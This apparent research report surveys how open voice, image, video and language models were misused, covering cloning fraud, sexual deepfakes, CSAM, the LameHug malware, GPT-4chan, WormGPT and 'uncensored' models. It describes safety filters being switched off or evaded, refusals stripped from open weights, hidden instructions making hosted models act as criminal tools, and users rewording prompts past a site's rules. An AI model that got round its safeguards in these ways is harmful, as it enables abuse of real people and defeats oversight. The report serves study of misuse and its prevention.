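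According to the card for Microsoft's *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B*, the developers left out the acoustic tokenizer, the part that encodes a voice sample, so that users couldn't create their own numerical descriptions of voices. The generator can imitate voices well, and in Microsoft's tests it scored 0.695 for similarity to the sample on one standard set of recordings, ahead of VALL-E 2 and Voicebox, two cloners whose developers never released them. A skilled programmer might still work out the description for a new voice, but most people could no longer clone someone by uploading a clip.

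This design hinders the impersonation that Microsoft warned about in August, when it released the encoder with everything else. It also makes the model less useful to patients, who would need Microsoft's help to recreate their own voices.

### What people can still download

Microsoft removed the code for the long-form model but not all of the weights. Its *VibeVoice-1.5B* page still offers the smaller version as a 5.41 GB download, and its Hugging Face collection, *VibeVoice*, shows 35,100 downloads of it. By the automatic score, the smaller version copies voices less closely than the larger one. But when Peng and colleagues asked 20 people to rate how closely the output resembled the sample, the smaller version averaged 3.66 out of 5, ahead of two rival models at 3.19 and 3.15.

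The 7B model is missing from Microsoft's collection, but Bezzam's page offers a version of it with a worked example of voice cloning. Volunteers also maintain a fork of the code, *VibeVoice* (2025). On 6 September, two days after the deletion, they announced that they would add fine-tuning code. Microsoft had listed training code among its plans but had not yet released any. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* is another copy, which restores the missing code from that fork. The MIT License allows these copies and changes.

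Bezzam's card also lists safeguards: a spoken disclaimer in every recording, an inaudible watermark, and a log of requests. Users can remove the disclaimer and the watermark, just as they can remove the filters in face-swap tools, and Microsoft has no obvious way to log requests on a private computer.

Peng and colleagues don't discuss misuse in their paper. They presented it at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, months after the withdrawal, and still told readers the code was available on Microsoft's GitHub page.

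### Earlier cloners and their warnings

Jemine wrote Real-Time-Voice-Cloning for his master's degree at the University of Liège. He opened the 2019 README by presenting the project as an implementation of a research paper and referring readers to his thesis, *Automatic Multispeaker Voice Cloning* (Jemine, 2019). He didn't mention impersonation there, although it was an obvious use for a program that copied anyone's voice in five seconds. By October 2024 the project had 52,392 stars and 8,767 forks (ecosyste.ms, *Real-Time-Voice-Cloning*).

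James Betker worried more openly about Tortoise TTS, which he released in 2022. He wrote in its README that the results had made him wonder whether the project was ethical, and that it was easy to think of ways to misuse it. He released it anyway, for several reasons. Tortoise was best at reading books aloud, and its imitations of public figures would fool few people because he had not trained it on their voices. He withheld the details of its training and published a second model that could recognise its output. He also argued that if a hobbyist could build such a tool at home, any company or government could too.

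Betker thought about misuse more carefully than most developers, but his warning is too vague to count as a prediction because he left readers to imagine the harms. Two of his reassurances also depended on Tortoise imitating voices poorly, so they would no longer hold once somebody improved it.

Singing-voice converters take a recording of one person singing and change the voice while keeping the tune and timing. The developers of so-vits-svc, one of the best known in 2023, wrote that they had built it to let their favourite anime characters sing, and that using it on real people went against their intentions. The developers of RVC (Retrieval-based Voice Conversion), released that year, advertised that users could train a voice on about ten minutes of speech. They said that they had no control over the software and that all responsibility lay with its users.

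Fans used such converters to create songs in the voices of real singers who had never recorded them. In April 2023 an anonymous musician released "Heart on My Sleeve", which imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, and streaming services removed it within days. The public doesn't know for certain which converter the musician used. The so-vits-svc developers had stated an unusually narrow purpose, but the program could copy a rapper as easily as a cartoon character, and many more people wanted to hear the rapper. The developers clearly expected people to use it on real voices, since they asked users not to, but this doesn't mean they predicted fraud.

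The researchers who released VoiceCraft in 2024 acknowledged that criminals could misuse voice cloning, according to The Decoder's *Open source voice cloning model Voice Craft steamrolls over OpenAI's ethical concerns*. They argued that an open release would help other researchers develop countermeasures, and they were also working on watermarks and ways to detect synthetic speech. Their argument is reasonable if those defences reach the public before fraudsters do, but people could download VoiceCraft while the defences were still being researched.

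### Fraud without a named tool

Criminals use cloned voices for fraud, but there is little evidence about which programs they use. In August 2026, 姚, a journalist for China's state news agency Xinhua, wrote in *莫让人工智能“偷声”击穿社会信任* (2026) that a little over ten seconds of audio was enough to copy a person's voice and emotional tone. The Chinese newspaper 齐鲁晚报 reported in *个人声线被训练成AI语音包明码倒卖* (2026) that sellers were openly offering "voice packs" trained on individuals' voices, and that cloning had become a new method of fraud. Sellers could make such packs with any of several tools.

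Saleem (2026), in *AI Voice Cloning Scams Are Now Draining As Much As $635,000*, reports losses of up to $635,000 after criminals obtained five seconds of a relative's speech. That figure is a maximum, so we can't infer from it the typical loss or the number of victims. Jemine's program also needed only five seconds of speech in 2019, which suggests that the quality of cloned voices has improved more than the required sample length has changed.

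Investigators can seldom identify the cloning tool used in a fraudulent phone call because the call leaves so little evidence. Most victims don't record it, and the phone line degrades the sound in any recording they do make. A watermark helps only if the caller left it in and it survived the call. Someone who runs an open cloner at home also leaves no account, payment or server records with a company.

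An automated call from January 2024 shows how much it can take to identify the tool behind a cloned voice. The call used a fake Joe Biden voice to urge New Hampshire residents not to vote. MIT News' *3 Questions* (2024) mentions it alongside fraud aimed at particular people. Paul Carpenter, a magician who said he had been hired to make the recording, told NBC News that he had used ElevenLabs, a commercial service. This case had a recording, a public investigation, and a man willing to talk to reporters, but a family that has wired money to a stranger rarely has any of these.

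Commercial services are therefore likely to be over-represented among the cases where the tool is named, whichever kind of software criminals prefer. No fraud has been traced to Tortoise or Real-Time-Voice-Cloning, but that is only weak evidence that nobody used them for fraud, so it is too early to label any of these projects a *false alarm*. In the table, "open" means that no traced case has settled the question.

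| Tool | Stated purpose | Misuse warned of | Misuse documented | Time to misuse | Who adapted it | Restriction tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-Time-Voice-Cloning (2019) | Implementing a research paper | None in the README's opening | Open | Open | Hobbyists | None known |
| Tortoise TTS (2022) | Reading text aloud in many voices | Misuse in general | Open | Open | Hobbyists | Training details held back; a detector |
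| so-vits-svc (2023) | Making anime characters sing | Use on real people | Unauthorised songs in singers' voices; fraud open | Months at most | Hobbyists | A request to avoid real people |
| RVC (2023) | Voice conversion from little data | None specific; responsibility left to users | Unauthorised songs in singers' voices; fraud open | Months at most | Hobbyists | None known |
| VoiceCraft (2024) | Speech research | Criminal use of cloned voices | Open | Open | Open | Work on watermarks and detection |
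| VibeVoice (2025) | Research on long conversations | Impersonation, fraud, disinformation | "Widespread misuse", kind undisclosed | Ten days at most | Volunteers | Code and 7B model withdrawn; later model without an encoder |

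## Why did open image and video generators become tools for sexual abuse imagery?

Developers released models whose training data included sexual images and relied on filters that users could turn off. Other people then found cheap ways to add a real person's face and built websites that did this for anyone. The main example is Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. CompVis, a research group in Munich, developed it with partners including Stability AI, a London start-up that announced the public release in August 2022. Stable Diffusion could generate a whole scene, whereas face-swapping tools needed an existing pornographic video.

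### Sexual images in the training data

Stable Diffusion was trained on images from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion links to captioned images on the web. In *LAION-5B*, the March 2022 announcement, Beaumont (2022) called the collection "uncurated", recommended it for research and advised against using it to build finished products. LAION, the group behind it, also published a score estimating how likely each image was to be unsafe, so that developers could leave out the worst ones. By that measure, about 67 million of the 2.3 billion images with English captions, or 2.9%, were unsafe.

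CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* says the developers chose training images by size, attractiveness, and LAION's estimate of whether they carried a watermark. It doesn't mention using LAION's safety score. It acknowledges that the data "contains adult material" and that the model is unfit for products without further safety measures.

LAION did not warn that its image collection contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It had said that it filtered out illegal content as far as possible, but Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found hundreds of known abuse images in the collection. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known CSAM. That method can't find abuse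 images that nobody has yet added to a database.

A few hundred images among billions may not have taught the model much. Thorn, a child-protection charity, gives a second reason for concern in a case study from Partnership on AI (2024), which is that the training data included both explicit pictures of adults and innocent pictures of children. Image generators can combine things they learned separately, as in the example prompt on Stable Diffusion's model card, an astronaut riding a horse on Mars. The same ability lets an abuser combine a child's face with an adult's nudity.

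### A filter for the viewer's benefit

People were misusing Stable Diffusion before its public release. The model leaked while only selected researchers had official access, and ActuIA reports that users of the forum 4chan made nude images with it. On 18 August, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) warned that people could use it to fake pictures of public figures.

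The developers wrote in the model card that Stable Diffusion was for "research purposes only", though their examples of research included making art and design. They copied their list of misuses from the card for DALL-E Mini, an earlier and much cruder image generator. The two entries closest to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) are "Impersonating individuals without their consent" and "Sexual content without consent of the people who might see it". The second is about the viewer's consent and doesn't mention the person in the picture.

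Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a filter that removes pictures that "may not be desired by the model user". That purpose does not cover a user who wants to make a nude picture of a colleague. The company added that users could "readily" adjust the filter and called ethical and legal use "your responsibility". It also chose a licence that allowed commercial use, although the model card restricted the model to research.

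Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that users could also switch the filter off with a small edit to the code that runs the model. Rando, Paleka and colleagues found in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* that people could easily get disturbing pictures past the filter even when it was on. The developers had documented it so poorly that Rando and colleagues had to reverse-engineer it to learn what it blocked. The poor documentation also made it harder for well-meaning app makers to improve the filter.

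Stable Diffusion's developers warned of the right harm but the wrong victim. They listed impersonation and unwanted sexual content separately, but did not warn that people might combine the two.

This blind spot was common. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned with AI-Generated Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery*, examined 39 highly cited papers on defences against synthetic media. Thirty-four did not mention non-consensual intimate imagery, and the other five mentioned it only in passing. Most of the researchers were working on ways to tell viewers that a picture was fake, which does little to help a woman if the classmates who see the picture already know it is fake.

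### Teaching a model one person's face

At first, people who made non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) with Stable Diffusion mostly targeted celebrities. In September 2022, a method called DreamBooth made it possible to target almost anyone. The user fine-tunes the model on three to five photos of a person, paired with a made-up word, until the model associates the word with that person's face. The user can then include the word in any prompt to get a picture of that person in the scene the prompt describes.

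Adapters reduced the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. Suppose one layer of a model is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, or a million numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. An adapter method called LoRA leaves them fixed and trains two smaller grids, one of 1,000 by 8 and one of 8 by 1,000. Multiplied together, these make a full-sized grid of adjustments to add to the original. The user trains and shares only 16,000 numbers for that layer, and anyone with the same base model can load them.

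*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found uploaders who said they had trained an adapter on as few as 20 pictures. A YouTube tutorial advertised 15-minute training on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Such a card was expensive, but gamers and hobbyists could buy one. People who downloaded a finished adapter didn't have to train anything.

To count the publicly available models of this kind, Hawkins and colleagues collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a hosting platform popular with makers of AI images. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, and people had downloaded them 14,908,183 times since November 2022. About 80% were also tagged LoRA. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted individual women, mostly actresses and musicians. The "Celebrity" tag was used loosely, since one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

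A few people made a large share of these models. The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts. About half the accounts uploaded only one each, and one account uploaded 975. Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive, at least on the site itself, where users tipped the makers about $1,500 in the site's currency, or roughly four cents per model.

For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate pictures, so they could not count how many of the models people used for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" but only 46 of them "nsfw". Civitai banned sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to be discreet. Some still wrote that they had trained their models on explicit pictures. The 15 million downloads show a large demand for realistic pictures of particular women, but one download might lead to no sexual images or to thousands.

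Hawkins and colleagues also labelled 15,349 models by hand to compare Stable Diffusion with Flux, a newer open-weight image generator from Black Forest Labs. Only 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion variants imitated a real person, against 29% of the Flux variants. Flux came out in August 2024, and by that December 44.3% of new Flux adapters on Civitai were of real people. The researchers attribute this to Flux's better pictures and cheaper customisation, which also appeal to legitimate artists.

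### Apps that need no skill

Other people packaged these methods for customers who would never train an adapter. Qiwei and colleagues note that many undressing apps are wrappers around open research code. Kamachee and colleagues cite a finding by the research company Graphika that 34 providers of synthetic NCII drew more than 24 million visitors in September 2023.

Apps that don't advertise undressing can still be used for it. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) tested 155 face-swap apps from Apple's and Google's app stores, using four pairs of AI-generated pictures, each with one clothed person and one nude body. About 70% of the apps had no safeguard against putting the clothed person's face on the nude body, including 80% of those from Apple's store and 59% of those from Google's. None of the developers described their product as a nudification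 app, so Apple and Google could not have found the unsafe ones by looking for that purpose. The study did not measure how customers used the apps.

### Child sexual abuse material

Offenders also adapted Stable Diffusion to make CSAM. Thorn reports that the most popular tools for this in dark-web abuse communities in 2024 were still versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that people had trained further on adult pornography. Some offenders trained adapters on real abuse images.

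Stability AI denies releasing Stable Diffusion 1.5. According to the AI Incident Database, another start-up, Runway, created that version, while Stability AI paid for the computing. Neither company can recall the model, because so many people have it on their own machines. "We can't take that back," said Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection in an Associated Press report that Fortune (2023) republished.

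The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM and has it removed, publishes the best regular figures. Pandey reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex.

The growth in video was even faster. CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* gives the IWF's totals as 13 AI videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. The 2025 total matters more than the 26,362% increase, which is so large mainly because the 2024 total was tiny. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 images and videos combined for 2025, up 14% from 2024.

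These counts include only what analysts found, so they depend partly on where the analysts looked and leave out whatever offenders kept to themselves. They also don't separate open models from closed ones. Reports to a British service that helps children remove sexual images of themselves also suggest that the problem is growing. The service received 420 reports of images that children believed were fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those fakes may have been made with ordinary photo editing.

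### Did cleaner training data help?

Three months after the first release, Stability AI tried removing sexual images from the training data. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, explained why in a post quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." The same reasoning applied to version 1. LAION's safety scores had been available since March, so the developers could have acted on them before the August release.

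Kamachee and colleagues compared three generations of the model on Civitai. They searched for pictures using the words "nsfw", "nude" and "naked", and counted the adapted models with a sexual tag.

| Generation | Sexual search hits | Models with a sexual tag | Sexual models for each non-sexual one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x (from August 2022) | More than 179,000 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (from November 2022) | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
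| SDXL (July 2023) | More than 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The true gap in search results is probably wider, because Civitai stops counting at 100,000 per search. Kamachee and colleagues see a strong association between filtering the data and less sexual use, but they say changes in model design or user preferences may also have contributed.

Version 2 was unpopular for almost everything. The ratios in the table imply that it had about 930 non-sexual models, against roughly 76,000 for version 1. At version 1's rate, people adapting version 2 would have made about 456 sexual models. They made 186, about 60% fewer, which is a substantial drop but far smaller than the drop in the raw counts.

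However, that calculation leaves out the filter's effect in driving users away. One Reddit user wrote that people had "abandoned" version 2 because it could not make sexual images. Another complained that it was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology*, reports that those other losses came from a change to the text encoder, the part that interprets the prompt, rather than the filter. Stability AI had replaced the encoder with one that recognized fewer famous names.

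The filter also made ordinary pictures worse. Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Version 2.1 used a looser filter that still removed adult content, and the company said this version drew people better. Sexual use stayed low across the 2.x versions, which is some evidence that the lack of sexual training images limited it, apart from the damage to ordinary pictures. The evidence isn't conclusive, because by December many users had already settled on version 1 and the tools that worked with it.

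Using SDXL to prove that unfiltered training data leads to sexual use would be circular, because the model's heavy sexual use is the main evidence that its data was unfiltered. Kamachee and colleagues infer from this use that Stability AI had resumed training on sexual images, but the company's technical report doesn't describe that part of the data. A Stability AI spokesperson said the models after version 1.5 had safeguards against CSAM, including filtered training data.

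The filter probably did reduce sexual use of version 2, though nobody can say by how much. Mostaque pointed out that users could fine-tune sexual content back in, but few did, perhaps because version 1 was still free to download. Comparing the two versions therefore doesn't show how well a filter would work if no unfiltered model were available.

### The same pattern in video

Kamachee and colleagues looked for the same pattern in video generators in a study published in December 2025 and since revised. They took general-purpose video models on Hugging Face that dated from 2024 or later and had more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025, and grouped them into ten families. From more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, they chose the few where they could count results: six Reddit forums (three of them sexual), Civitai, and an archive of Civitai's models.

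They then calculated each family's share of the non-sexual results and of the sexual results. In the table, "12 / 40" would mean 12% of the non-sexual results and 40% of the sexual ones. A dash means they had no figure.

| Model family | Reddit search hits | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 15.8 / 40.1 | 41.2 / 62.0 | 90.6 / 94.1 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0 / 45.5 | 8.8 / 7.8 | – |
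| HunyuanVideo | 8.7 / 6.0 | 23.7 / 15.9 | 3.3 / 4.9 |
| LTX-Video | 10.9 / 0.5 | 2.5 / 5.9 | 6.1 / 1.0 |
| SeedVR2 | 4.7 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.1 | – |
| CogVideoX | 7.9 / 0.6 | 0.8 / 0.7 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | 7.7 / 2.3 | 5.6 / 4.0 | – |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 10.1 / 4.7 | – | – |
| Cosmos | 6.0 / 0.1 | 3.7 / 3.0 | – |
| Mochi 1 | 4.4 / 0.2 | 13.6 / 0.7 | – |

Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the only model family with a larger share of the sexual results than of the non-sexual ones on all three measures. Wan and Stable Video Diffusion together account for about 86% of the sexual hits on Reddit. On Civitai, however, people used Wan to make nearly all the videos, sexual or not, so its lead there reflects its general popularity more than any particular appeal to people making pornography. Kamachee and colleagues say HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video are also overrepresented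 in sexual results, but this is true of each on only one of the three measures. Some of their search terms were ordinary words, such as "mochi" and "cosmos", so a few hits may have nothing to do with AI.

Sexual content is also only a proxy for NCII. The researchers used it because searching for NCII itself would have been unethical and possibly illegal, and they assumed that the two rise and fall together. But many sexual images show invented adults or cartoon characters, so nobody depicted in them is harmed. The proxy may be especially weak on Civitai, where the ban on sexual images of real people gave abusers a reason to post NCII elsewhere. The figures are good evidence of which models can produce sexual material and are popular for it, but they don't measure how many real people each model has harmed.

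The developers published very little about the risk. Kamachee and colleagues checked the technical reports and licences for all ten families. Only Alibaba mentioned removing sexual material from its training data, in a single sentence, and only the developers of Cosmos reported testing for sexual content. None described a staged release or further training to suppress sexual output. The licences of five families prohibit NCII, but some of these bans may have been added after release. Daffalla and colleagues note that Stability AI added one to its usage policy fairly recently. The researchers wrote to all the developers and got one reply, from the CogVideoX team, who said they had filtered and tested but gave no details.

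By 2025 these developers had the example of Stable Diffusion, so they had probably thought of the risk even though they didn't mention it. Alibaba's statement that it had filtered all its training data also complicates the case for filtering, because Wan still became the most prominent model for sexual video. Either the filter was weak or users trained the ability back in, and Alibaba has published too little to tell which.

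| Tool | Stated purpose | Misuse warned of | Misuse documented | Time to misuse | Who adapted it | Restriction tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x (2022) | Research, including art and design | Impersonation; sexual content shown to unwilling viewers | NCII and CSAM | None: people misused a leaked copy before release | Runway, hobbyists, app makers, offenders | Removable filter; licence terms |
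| Stable Diffusion 2.x (2022) | A base for others to fine-tune | Sexual images of children | Open | Open | Hobbyists | Filtered training data |
| Stable Video Diffusion (2023) | General video generation | NCII, in a licence that may postdate release | Sexual videos; NCII inferred | Two years at most | Hobbyists | Licence terms |
| Wan 2.x (2025) | General video generation | None in the technical report or licence | Sexual videos; NCII inferred | Months at most | Hobbyists | Filtered training data, by Alibaba's account |

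### Grok, a closed model

Closed models can also be used for abuse on this scale. Grok is a closed model that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on its own servers and has built into the social network X. In late December 2025, X users found that they could get Grok to undress women in photographs posted there. Qiwei and colleagues report that after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of an undressed woman on a rocket, users requested 4.4 million images in a week, up from about 311,000 the week before. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that more than 3 million were sexualised and that at least 23,000 of those showed children.

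Kamachee and colleagues had looked at Grok's video generator a month earlier. It accounted for 12.7% of the sexual discussion in their Reddit sample, but its share of discussion was lower in the sexual forums than in the others. Anyone relying on those figures would not have expected the abuse in December, which came through a different feature, image editing. Users needed no download, adapter or graphics card, and the victims' photographs were already on the site.

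Because xAI ran the model itself, it could change what every user was able to do, and it later put the feature behind a paywall. Nobody can do that to the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on people's computers. But this control protects people only if the company uses it. OpenAI used it with DALL-E 2, a closed image generator released four months before Stable Diffusion. It removed sexual images from the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, and suspended suspicious users. Researchers still got the model to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used it to make NCII on a large scale.

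## What have open language models been turned to, and was it what developers feared?

People have used open language models for writing hateful posts, for help with malware and, most visibly, for sexual chat. Opponents of open release had worried more about mass political disinformation, biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, so the same model can write a job application or a fake invoice.

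People can misuse an open model by running it unchanged, fine-tuning it for a new aim, or building it into a larger tool. Developers can foresee misuse of the unchanged model by testing what it already does, but misuse that depends on someone else's training data or software is harder to foresee.

### A coding model inside malware

In July 2025, attackers posing as ministry staff emailed Ukrainian officials from hijacked accounts. The attachment contained a program for stealing information, which Ukraine's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-UA) calls LameHug. LameHug sends written descriptions of what it should do to a language model and runs the commands that come back, whereas most malware carries its commands with it. According to MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking techniques, it was the first known malware to use a language model in this way during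 an attack.

The attackers behind LameHug used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The Hacker News (2025) describes it as fine-tuned for writing, fixing and reasoning about code, and the attackers used it for that purpose. A request for a command that lists a computer's files, for instance, could come from any system administrator. The stated purpose described the function the attackers wanted, but a reader could not have learned from it that spies would want the model. Alibaba is not known to have warned of such a use.

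Open weights probably mattered little here. According to the alert quoted in Security Affairs' *LameHug*, the malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, so the attackers did not need to run the model themselves. Other attackers have used a closed model in much the same way. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes HONESTCUE, malware that uses Google's Gemini to write part of its code.

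CERT-UA linked LameHug with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence. One version of the malware had the filename "AI_generator_uncensored_Canvas_PRO_v0.9.exe". The attackers apparently expected someone to open it believing it was an uncensored image generator.

### GPT-4chan

The volunteer research group EleutherAI released GPT-J in 2021. In its model card, *GPT-J 6B* (2021), the developers Wang and Komatsuzaki recommended it for generating text and for extracting features of English that other programs could use. They wrote that it was "not intended for deployment without fine-tuning, supervision, and/or moderation", because it might produce offensive text without warning, and advised having a person check the output.

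The developers warned about a defect but did not mention that someone might want offensive text or use the model for fraud or malware. The card now compares GPT-J with ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, so even these warnings may be later additions.

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, wanted offensive text. The Gradient (2022) reports that he fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from a 4chan politics board where racism and antisemitism are common. He then had bots pose as people and post the new model's output on the same board. They wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, until users noticed how often they were posting. In June 2022 he published a video about the experiment and put the model, GPT-4chan, on Hugging Face.

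Kilcher warned in the model card that GPT-4chan would very likely produce hate speech, and strongly recommended against using it in the real world without strict limits. The warning was specific and correct, but his own bots had posted on 4chan before he published it.

Hugging Face at first treated the warning as a reason to keep the model online. A user, KCramer, opened a discussion there titled *Decision to Post* by asking why Kilcher had deployed the bots. The company's chief executive replied that he disapproved of the experiment. The company had kept the model because the card and the video described its problems, and because it could help researchers study such text. It had also switched off the feature for trying the model on the page. After further criticism, Hugging Face restricted access and then disabled the download. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times,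 and one user had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

Kilcher challenged his critics to name "an actual, concrete instance of harm" that people could not also cause with GPT-J, or with "a simple database of swear words". He was asking about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. The Gradient replied that anyone building a hate-speech bot could now skip the training, and that a few days without a known victim proved very little. Kilcher had not released the code for his bots, so a copycat would still have had some work to do.

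GPT-J's open weights let Kilcher train the model on whatever he liked, whereas a company that fine-tunes closed models for customers could have refused his data. How much harm the bots did is less clear. Kilcher called the project a "prank" on a board whose users expected both bots and bad language. Critics in the discussion replied that teenagers read the board and that nobody there had agreed to take part in an experiment.

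### WormGPT, a model and then a brand

WormGPT went on sale on a hacking forum in 2023, at prices from €500 to €5,000. The seller described it as an alternative to ChatGPT for "all sorts of illegal stuff". SlashNext, a security company, had it write an email pressing an employee to pay a fake invoice, and found the result "remarkably persuasive".

Rafael Morais, the 23-year-old Portuguese programmer behind WormGPT, told Krebs on Security (2023) that the service had always run on GPT-J. SlashNext also named GPT-J as the base, according to Security Affairs. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored language models and crime, treats the use of GPT-J only as the seller's claim.

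If Morais told the truth, GPT-J gave the service a model that nobody could take away. It gave his customers nothing special. Morais himself said that WormGPT had "no difference from any other uncensored AI", or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules). About 200 people had paid for WormGPT, and Krebs doesn't report any fraud traced to them.

WormGPT's stated purpose changed within weeks of the first press reports. Its makers announced, "We are uncensored, not blackhat!" and began advertising it as a private alternative to ChatGPT. Morais said he had blocked requests about ransomware and financial crime. Over the same period, the seller's account was still posting on the forum that WormGPT would write malware most antivirus programs would miss.

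Other sellers then took over the WormGPT name. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* covers an investigation by the security company Cato Networks into two of their products. One gave buyers access to xAI's Grok through a wrapper, and the other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. Both sellers had added hidden instructions for the model to behave as WormGPT.

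The makers of Xanthorox, another criminal toolkit, also exaggerated its independence. They advertised it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google's investigators found it relied on commercial models, including Gemini. Criminals have good reason to keep their requests off Google's servers, so a seller can charge more for a model that seems private.

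Some products may be what their sellers say they are. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, considers the recent WormGPT 4 and its rival KawaiiGPT purpose-built for attacks. Techzine's *Malicious LLMs lower the threshold for cybercrime* reports that such tools now cost as little as $50 a month. But the name WormGPT is no evidence that a product contains GPT-J or any other open model.

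### "Uncensored" variants

Developers of chat models usually train them to refuse some requests. In an open model, those refusals are part of the weights, so people who have the weights can remove them. Lin and colleagues tested samples of models altered by two common methods. The altered models answered 78% and 68% of harmful requests, compared with 21% and 13% for the original models.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had made 8,164 compressed copies, which need less memory and so run on ordinary computers. Before November 2025, people published about 89 new originals a month. Then a free tool automated most of the work, and the rate rose to about 338.

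Lin and colleagues had earlier found 11,598 uncensored models, but the two totals don't show a decline. About three quarters of their models were compressed copies, which leaves roughly 2,950 others. Their definition also covers models that never had safeguards. The most downloaded model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had more than 19 million downloads, but it is a general-purpose model that people mostly adapt for ordinary work, so its popularity is almost no evidence of misuse.

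People seem to choose models to alter because they are widely used, so download counts would have predicted their choices better than the developers' stated purposes. 10a Labs found that Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen each account for roughly 30% of uncensored repositories. The share of new uncensored repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, which the researchers attribute mainly to Qwen's availability.

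People who alter models often state their purposes bluntly. Lin and colleagues sorted the models by their uploaders' tags and descriptions, and one model could fall into several categories.

| Function in the uploader's description | Models |
|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 |
| Sexual or dark role-play | 3,446 |
| Other sexual content | 2,411 |
| Sexual storytelling | 2,369 |
| Violent content | 832 |
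| Unrestricted coding | 807 |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 |

Models for sexual role-play outnumber those for hacking by more than eight to one. Like sexual pictures of invented adults, most of this role-play probably harms nobody. It becomes misuse when, for example, someone uses a model to harass a real person or to produce sexual material about children.

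Lin and colleagues found that Muah.AI, a role-play website with more than 14,000 active users, ran on two models from Dolphin, a popular uncensored family, and had renamed them so that customers would not recognise them. Customers who paid more could also use GPT-4, a closed model. Journalists had reported that some users' prompts described child sexual abuse. The site banned such prompts and began removing them, but users found wordings that got past the rules.

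### How many of the apps are malicious?

Estimates of how many apps built on uncensored models are malicious vary widely. 10a Labs found 1,643 such apps on GitHub and classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues found 229 and judged that only 14, about 6%, were designed for malicious services. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling, and the researchers thought most of the other apps had benign purposes.

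The studies used different definitions and methods. 10a Labs used a single pass by an AI classifier, with no human check. It counted apps for hacking, fraud and malware, as well as content that exploits missing safeguards. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read the code and descriptions over seven days. Their smaller figure is better checked, but 10a Labs' covers a later period and many more apps. Only nine of the 1,643 were dedicated malware generators. Another 257 were cybersecurity tools, which defenders or attackers might use.

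Commercial websites look worse. Lin and colleagues identified 52 that ran on open uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered hacking help or malicious code. But two of the seven directories they searched list only sexual chatbots, so the sample overstates the share of sexual sites. On three underground forums, the researchers found just 32 listings that involved uncensored models. Some posters there explained how to build a substitute for WormGPT instead of paying for it.

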